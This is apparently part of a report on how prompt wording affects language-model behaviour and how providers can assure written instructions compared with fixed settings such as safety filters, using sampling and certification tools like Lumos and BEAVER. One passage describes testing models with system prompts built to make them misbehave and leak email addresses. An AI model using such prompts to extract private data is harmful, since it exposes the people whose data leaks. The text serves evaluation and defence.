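One example asks which animal does not lay eggs. Changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the prompt template made the model switch from the correct answer, dogs, to chickens. The effect of "lay" and "eggs" together barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61. But the effect of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" together fell from 0.52 to −0.06, so the combination that included the negation no longer supported the right answer.

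Qin and colleagues then scored 50 open models on how much these effects changed between templates that differed only in details such as capitals and separators. For an effect that goes from *a* to *b*, the score is |*a* − *b*| divided by the average of |*a*| and |*b*|. Any effect that reverses sign gets the maximum score of 2, however small the effect is. The models' average scores ranged from 1.27 to 1.75. Many effects changed even when the answer stayed the same, so a stable answer doesn't imply stable processing. This instability matters to an operator only if a further change to the prompt would alter the answer.

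Four factors were associated with lower sensitivity scores: training on examples of instructions and responses, more parameters, worked examples in the prompt, and a dense design, in which every part of the model processes every word. A mixture-of-experts design instead sends each piece of text to a few specialized parts, and Qin and colleagues suggest that a small change in the prompt may send the text to different ones. The same four factors reduced sensitivity on open-ended tasks with paraphrased and reordered instructions, so the finding isn't limited to formatting changes.

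All four factors mainly stabilized combinations of a few words, while combinations of many words remained unstable. This might help explain why a rule such as "never modify a function without the comment" did badly on some models, since the model has to combine a negation, an action and an exception. But Qin and colleagues mostly measured combinations within questions and answer options, with the template as background, so their results don't test this directly.

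Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, propose an explanation based on the linguistic idea of a frame, which doesn't depend on the model's internals. The same facts can lead to different judgments depending on what the description emphasizes. They asked three small models whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Some prompts were neutral, and others drew attention to one of the three answers. Between 24% and 57% of the examples received different labels under different prompts.

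The changes usually followed the prompt's emphasis. Mistral 7B found 45% of the real contradictions under a prompt that stressed contradictions, compared with 19% under the neutral prompt. But emphasis can reduce accuracy. In a fact-checking task, a prompt that stressed evidence against a claim raised the share of false claims Mistral identified from 11% to 30%, but lowered the share of true claims it confirmed from 71% to 38%. Gupta and Tanwisuth's safety prompts shifted refusals in a similar way.

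Kim and colleagues deliberately changed the emphasis of their prompts, so the prompts were not equivalent rewordings. Their account is most useful for edits that keep the rule but change what stands out. Under that account, moving an exception to the front of a safety policy should make judges more lenient. DeepSeek instead gave a stricter verdict on a public-health article, but one record is weak evidence of the overall direction. Kim and colleagues propose testing several paraphrases of each frame to show whether the emphasis or the particular sentence causes the change.

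## Assuring free-text instructions compared with fixed parameters

Assurance is evidence and argument that a system will behave within stated limits in use. A bank might have to convince a regulator that its chatbot doesn't give investment advice, and the model's provider might want to make the same claim about every bank it serves. Sensitivity to wording seems to make both claims harder to support when the control is a written instruction than when it is a setting on a menu. The argument has four steps:

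1. Equivalent wordings of an instruction can produce different behavior.
2. Evidence from testing one wording therefore doesn't fully carry over to another.
3. Operators can word an instruction in unlimited ways, but a menu has a short list of values.
4. A provider can therefore assure less about free-text instructions than about fixed parameters.

### Which claims become harder to support

A model can behave differently under equivalent wordings of an instruction, as Claude Sonnet 5 did when a coding rule was rewritten as a conditional. Sometimes the effect is too small to detect, and a test result from one wording then applies well to others. But testers can't know in advance when the effect will be small.

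Nobody has a list of the wordings that operators will write, so a provider can't draw a random sample of them. This is a bigger problem than the unlimited number of wordings, because the error of a random sample depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the population. A pollster, for example, can estimate the views of a whole country from a thousand people chosen at random.

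An operator launching a product deploys one exact text and can test that text as it stands. Wording variance therefore doesn't affect the result, though it matters for the other claims in the table.

| Claim | Free text | Fixed parameter |
|---|---|---|
| The product works on today's model | The operator tests its exact text | The operator tests the value it chose |
| It will still work after a small edit | The operator has to retest, since a harmless edit can change behavior | The operator can test the other values in advance |
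| It will still work after a model update | The operator has to retest its text | The provider can test every value before release, but the operator still has to check its own product |
| The control works for every operator | The provider can only sample wordings or rely on operators' own tests | The provider can test every value, but not every product |

Even if the operator's wording is fixed, the full text the model receives can change. The operator's software may insert details that differ between conversations, such as the date or a customer's name, and the provider may change its own hidden instructions.

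Free-text instructions most weaken the claim that a rule works for every operator. Suppose 10,000 operators each write their own version of a rule and 2% of the versions fail. The rule would then fail in 200 products, and the provider couldn't find them by testing its recommended wording. A faulty menu value would be worse in that it would fail for everyone who chose it, but the provider could detect the fault once and fix it for all of them.

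### What current fixed parameters do

Google's safety filters for Gemini have two features that help with assurance. First, a stricter threshold blocks everything a looser one would, as long as the filter gives the content the same rating. No written policy has this property by construction. Second, a blocked request returns an error code, such as "safety" or "jailbreak", so an operator can count the blocks. When a model declines a topic because of a written instruction, it responds in ordinary prose that someone has to recognize as a refusal.

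A model update can still change what a fixed parameter does. On Gemini 2.5 and later models, a filter is off unless the operator sets it, which implies that earlier models had a different default. An operator that never touched the setting could have lost a filter by moving to a newer model. The values available for a parameter can also depend on the model. OpenAI's reasoning-effort setting limits how much a model reasons before it answers. The API reference lists seven values for it, from "none" to "max", but not every model supports all of them.

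OpenAI's verbosity setting is the closest of the three to what operators would otherwise write in a prompt. OpenAI's guide to the setting reports how many tokens (pieces of text) GPT-5 mini produced for two requests.

| Request | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A poem about a boy and his first dog | 560 | 849 | 1,288 |
| A Python program that sorts a million numbers | 575 | 943 | 2,381 |

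Each figure in the guide comes from a single reply, so the figures can't support its conclusion that the setting "reliably scales" the length and depth of the output. The effect also differed between the two requests, as going from low to high multiplied the token count by 2.3 for the poem and by 4.1 for the program. The counts probably include hidden reasoning, because the shortest program is much too short to account for 575 tokens.

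The guide doesn't compare the setting with a written request for the same length. A fair comparison would run the low setting many times, run a dozen wordings of "keep it brief" equally often, and compare the average lengths and how much they vary.

A menu value may itself be a written instruction that the operator can't see. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Verbosity Low not working with Reasoning None + GPT 5.1 API*, one user claimed that the API turns the verbosity setting into a line of hidden prompt text that asks for a level from 1 to 10, with "low" becoming 1, "medium" 2 and "high" 5. The claim is unconfirmed, but if it is right, the setting still has an advantage over free text, because every operator gets the same line and OpenAI can test it. The model would also have to reconcile that line with the rest of the prompt. The thread began with a complaint that "low" had no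 effect when reasoning was off, but the user who described the hidden text found that verbosity worked regardless of the reasoning setting.

### How menus multiply, and what they can't express

Each setting added to a menu multiplies the number of possible combinations. Google's five filters with four values each give 4⁵, or 1,024, combinations, and a sixth would bring the total to 4,096. Testers rarely need to try them all. If the filters work independently, testing each of the 20 values once is enough. If any two might interact, 16 well-chosen combinations include every possible pair of values from different filters, though they could miss a problem that occurs only when three particular values are set together.

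Combining a menu of fixed parameters with a system prompt causes more trouble. An operator may set verbosity to "high" and also write "answer in one sentence", and the provider can't have tested that setting with every possible wording of the instruction. Since most products have some written instructions, adding a menu reduces the number of rules that depend on wording but seldom eliminates them.

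A menu can also lack the rule an operator needs. None of Google's categories would stop an airline's assistant from discussing the weather. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a video-gaming forum that needs to identify posts about cheating in games. Even a well-tested menu provides no assurance about a rule it lacks, so these operators must either write the rule themselves and accept weaker evidence that it works, or go without it.

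*SafePyramid* also shows how hard it is to assure a long written policy. The test has 1,000 conversations between users and a chatbot, each paired with policies at three levels of difficulty. The simplest policies have about 16 independent rules. The next level adds exceptions and conditions, for about 29 rules, and the hardest has about 33 rules written in invented terminology. A model has to name every rule the conversation violates and no others. GPT-5.5, the best overall of the ten general-purpose models tested, did so in 54.0% of cases at the first level, 35.3% at the second and 12.9% at the third.

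These rates are low partly because one mistake makes the whole answer wrong. If GPT-5.5 judged each rule independently, 54.0% on 16 rules would correspond to about 96% accuracy per rule (0.96¹⁶ is about 0.52), and so would 35.3% on 29 rules. Much of the drop between the first two levels could therefore come from the number of rules. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to the exceptions and conditions, and they found that exceptions caused the most errors at the second level for most models. Because every added rule is another opportunity for error, an operator can't conclude that a whole policy usually works from evidence that each rule usually does.

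### What a sample of wordings can establish

A provider can still make a statistical claim about many wordings if it chooses a source and draws from it at random. Suppose it draws 59 wordings of a rule and the model passes on all of them. If 5% of the wordings in the source failed, the chance of 59 passes in a row would be 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%, and a higher failure share would make it smaller still. The provider can therefore say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of such wordings fail. To put the limit at a share *f*, the number of wordings *n* must satisfy:

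*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *f*)

The table also shows how many wordings the provider needs if it allows one failure. The provider has to decide whether to allow one before it sees the results.

| Limit on the share that fails | Wordings needed, no failures | Wordings needed, one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

What the result means depends on what counts as a pass. If the provider runs each wording once, the test can put an upper limit on the chance that a random wording fails in a random run, but it can't distinguish a model that always fails on one wording in 25 from a model that fails 4% of the time on every wording. An operator would want to know which problem the model has, because rewording would fix only the first.

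To put an upper limit on the share of bad wordings, the provider has to test each wording repeatedly. Suppose a wording is bad if the model follows it less than 90% of the time. A bad wording then has less than a 5% chance of passing 29 runs in a row. To account for the few bad wordings that would pass, the provider would need to test 62 wordings 29 times each, for a total of 1,798 runs without a failure. A model that complied 99% of the time under every wording would almost certainly fail that test, so the provider would have to allow some failures and run more tests.

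The calculation also assumes that the model doesn't change and that the provider draws the wordings independently and discards unsuitable ones without looking at how the model behaved. If the checker misses half of the wordings that fail, 59 passes only support an upper bound of about 10% on the share of failures.

The largest assumption is that operators' wordings resemble the ones in the source. Suppose a provider generates 59 paraphrases with a language model that always puts the command first, but a tenth of real operators start the rule with "if". If the tested model fails on all of those wordings, at least 10% of operators have a rule that fails, even though every paraphrase passed. Even if the provider knew that the other nine-tenths matched its source, it could claim only that the rule fails for at most 14.5% of operators (0.9 × 5% + 10%). Drawing more paraphrases from the same source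 would not reduce the 10%.

### What Lumos and BEAVER certify

*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for defining a source of prompts and drawing from it. The tester stores pieces of text in a graph, a network of linked items, and assigns each piece a probability. The program picks pieces at random, inserts them into a template, sends the prompt to the model and passes the reply to a separate checker. It then computes a confidence interval for how often the model behaves as required. For yes-or-no results, it can use the Clopper–Pearson method, which splits the 5% error equally between the two ends of the interval. With this method, 59 passes and no failures would give an upper limit of 6.1% on the failure rate, and lowering that limit to 5% would take 72 passes.

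In one example, Qwen2-VL, a model that accepts images, had to judge whether a car could turn right. The road was always clear, so the correct answer was always yes. With 200 random scenes for each kind of weather, the interval for the rate of correct answers was 78% to 88% in clear weather but 3% to 10% in heavy rain. A certificate based only on clear weather would have been valid but useless in the rain, and one based on a single style of wording has the same weakness.

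An operator could use Lumos to vary the verb, the order of clauses and the phrasing of an exception in a rule. The paper's examples cover other subjects, including bias, medical questions and harmful conversations, so they don't show how sensitive models are to such edits. Chaudhary and colleagues also acknowledge that the results depend on the checker's accuracy.

Lumos usually treats the model as a black box that it can only sample. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the probability that the model assigns to each possible next token. For one exact prompt, it builds a tree of possible replies by repeatedly extending the most probable unfinished branch. It checks each complete reply against a rule and separately totals the probabilities of replies that pass, replies that fail, and unresolved branches.

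In a made-up example, a model must answer with only "urgent" or "routine". BEAVER calculates that the replies "urgent" and "routine" have probabilities of 62% and 25%, and that "This is urgent", which breaks the rule, has 9%. The remaining 4% is unresolved, so the probability of compliance must lie between 87% and 91%. This range narrows as BEAVER resolves more branches. It needs no confidence level because it is calculated rather than estimated from repeated runs of the same wording.

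Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt risky if BEAVER proves that the probability of an acceptable reply is below 90%, and safe if BEAVER proves that it is at least 90%. They compared BEAVER with a sampling method on five open-weight models. BEAVER identified 1.2 times as many risky prompts in a test of insecure code and 7.6 times as many in a test of toxic language. But the sampling method also had to prove its results, by collecting distinct replies and adding up their probabilities. This is much harder than running a prompt a few hundred times and computing a confidence interval, which an operator can do through any API. The comparison therefore shows an advantage for BEAVER only when someone needs certainty about a prompt rather than 95% confidence.

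BEAVER can also cover a range of prompts. Wadhwa and colleagues drew 300 prompts per task, each combining a request with a system prompt designed to make the model misbehave. In a test for leaked email addresses, they found with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the prompts in their source were risky for each of the five models. This design handles both kinds of variation well because it makes a calculation for each prompt and samples prompts at random.

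For assurance, however, an operator needs to know how many prompts are safe, and many stayed undecided. On toxic language, Qwen3-4B was risky on 54 of the 300 prompts and safe on 142, and the other 104 were undecided. The share of safe prompts in that sample could therefore be anywhere from 47% to 82%. These were hostile system prompts, so the figures don't predict how the model would behave under ordinary operator instructions.

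BEAVER has practical limits too. It needs the model's token probabilities, so a provider could use it on its own models, but an operator with ordinary API access to a closed model could not. The replies in the tests had at most 32 tokens, far fewer than a typical customer-service answer, and longer replies require more computation. The guarantee applies only at temperature 1, where the model picks tokens according to their unadjusted probabilities.

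The temperature can substantially affect the result. Chaudhary and colleagues combined the two tools to test whether small models would reveal email addresses. For Qwen3 4B, the range for the average probability of keeping an address private was 52% to 76%. When they sampled one reply per prompt with the model's default settings, the range was 94% to 99%. They attribute the difference to those settings, which steer the model away from less likely replies. An operator that deploys the model with its default settings would learn little about its product from the first range.

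### Prompt text as evidence

These methods all examine a model's behavior. A regulator or customer may see only the system prompt, and Neumann and colleagues ask whether that text can serve as evidence. They reviewed 287 papers and found contradictory claims. Some papers report that explicit priorities keep a model's behavior consistent, while others report that outputs become less stable when a prompt contains more guidelines or is reordered. The review did not reassess the experiments behind these claims, so part of the contradiction may come from differences in models and tasks. It supports caution about relying on a prompt but can't show how often prompts fail.

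Neumann and colleagues warn of a "compliance illusion", in which a prompt appears to satisfy a principle but doesn't reliably produce the intended behavior. For example, an auditor who read only the career-reflection assistant's prompt would not have guessed how rarely the assistant challenged anyone.

Some government policies already use prompts as evidence. A US executive order from July 2025 requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality, and vendors may show neutrality by disclosing the system prompt, among other documents. Guidance from December 2025 mentions system prompts under training, company controls and changes by third parties, but not under model evaluations. Neumann and colleagues infer from this that the guidance treats reading the prompt as sufficient, which is a strong conclusion given that the guidance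 also covers testing a model's outputs for bias. Their narrower criticism, that the guidance doesn't explain how to test whether a disclosed prompt works, is more convincing.

Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, providers give the system prompt to the teams that evaluate a model, so evaluators can compare the text with the model's behavior. But the code doesn't require version records or a new evaluation when the prompt changes, so the evidence may describe a prompt that is no longer in use. By contrast, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency plans to apply change controls to prompts, as well as to models and data, in a trial of models that assess procurement applications.

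The same caution applies to fixed parameters. If a company discloses that it has set its hate-speech filter to "block most", an auditor knows which threshold applies, but not how much hate speech the filter misses. But two companies with the same model and the same setting have the same filter, so one good evaluation is useful for both, whereas two companies with similar prompts each need their own.

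### Ways to narrow the gap

A provider can offer tested templates with slots. For example, an airline could fill in "Do not discuss [topic], even if asked. Refer the customer to [contact]." The fixed words remove most of the variation in syntax, and the provider can test them with many topics. The slots also need limits. If the airline enters "weather, unless a flight is delayed" as the topic, it adds an exception the provider may never have tested. Templates may also need to differ by model, since the best style for the coding rule differed between models. Neumann and colleagues advise against standardizing particular words or templates unless tests show that they work across different systems.

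A provider could also let operators write freely and have a model rewrite their text into a standard form before deployment. Many wordings would then lead to the same final text. But the rewriting model can itself be sensitive to wording or change the rule's meaning, so the operator would have to approve the result. Weng and colleagues' annotators caught the few faulty rewrites in their study, but a provider that rewrote thousands of prompts automatically would deploy many faulty ones. Neumann and colleagues also cite research in which automatically generated prompts drifted from their intended meaning.

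The closest evidence on restructuring a policy comes from Zhang and colleagues, who compared models that read the whole policy with models that judged one rule at a time, with the relevant context already organized. On policies with exceptions and conditions, GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, a model built to apply custom policies, identified the exact set of violated rules in 2.0% of cases with the whole policy and 42.3% with one rule at a time. GPT-5.5 improved from 35.3% to 51.5% on those policies but fell from 54.0% to 47.8% on the simplest ones. The structure of a policy can therefore matter a lot, especially for specialized models. But the researchers didn't rewrite operators' text into a standard form, and judging 29 rules separately takes 29 calls to the model instead of one.

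Operators can also test paraphrases before release to learn how cautious they need to be about later edits, though this adds no evidence about the exact text they deploy. If 20 equivalent wordings give similar results, a short test may be enough after a small change, but if the results vary widely, every edit needs a full test. Operators can rerun the same wordings when the provider updates the model.

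An operator who picks the best-scoring of several paraphrases should retest it with new runs and report only the second result, because luck can inflate the first. Suppose the model follows ten wordings equally often, in 80% of runs, and the operator tries each one 20 times. The highest of the ten scores will average about 93% through luck alone. Neumann and colleagues recommend setting pass thresholds before release and recording each version of the prompt, which would also prevent an operator from lowering the standard after a disappointing test.

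Code gives the strongest assurance for rules that a program can check. A script could add the "# @tracked" comment, and the reflection assistant's software could cut off a reply after two sentences. OpenAI's API also lets developers constrain the text that the model sends to a tool by supplying a grammar, which is a formal description of the permitted outputs.

Code can enforce only the part of a rule that it can check. If a shop's refund system rejects any payment above $100, no wording of the prompt will let the assistant issue a larger one. But the assistant could still tell a customer that a $300 refund is on its way. To prevent that, the shop would need to write an instruction and test it.
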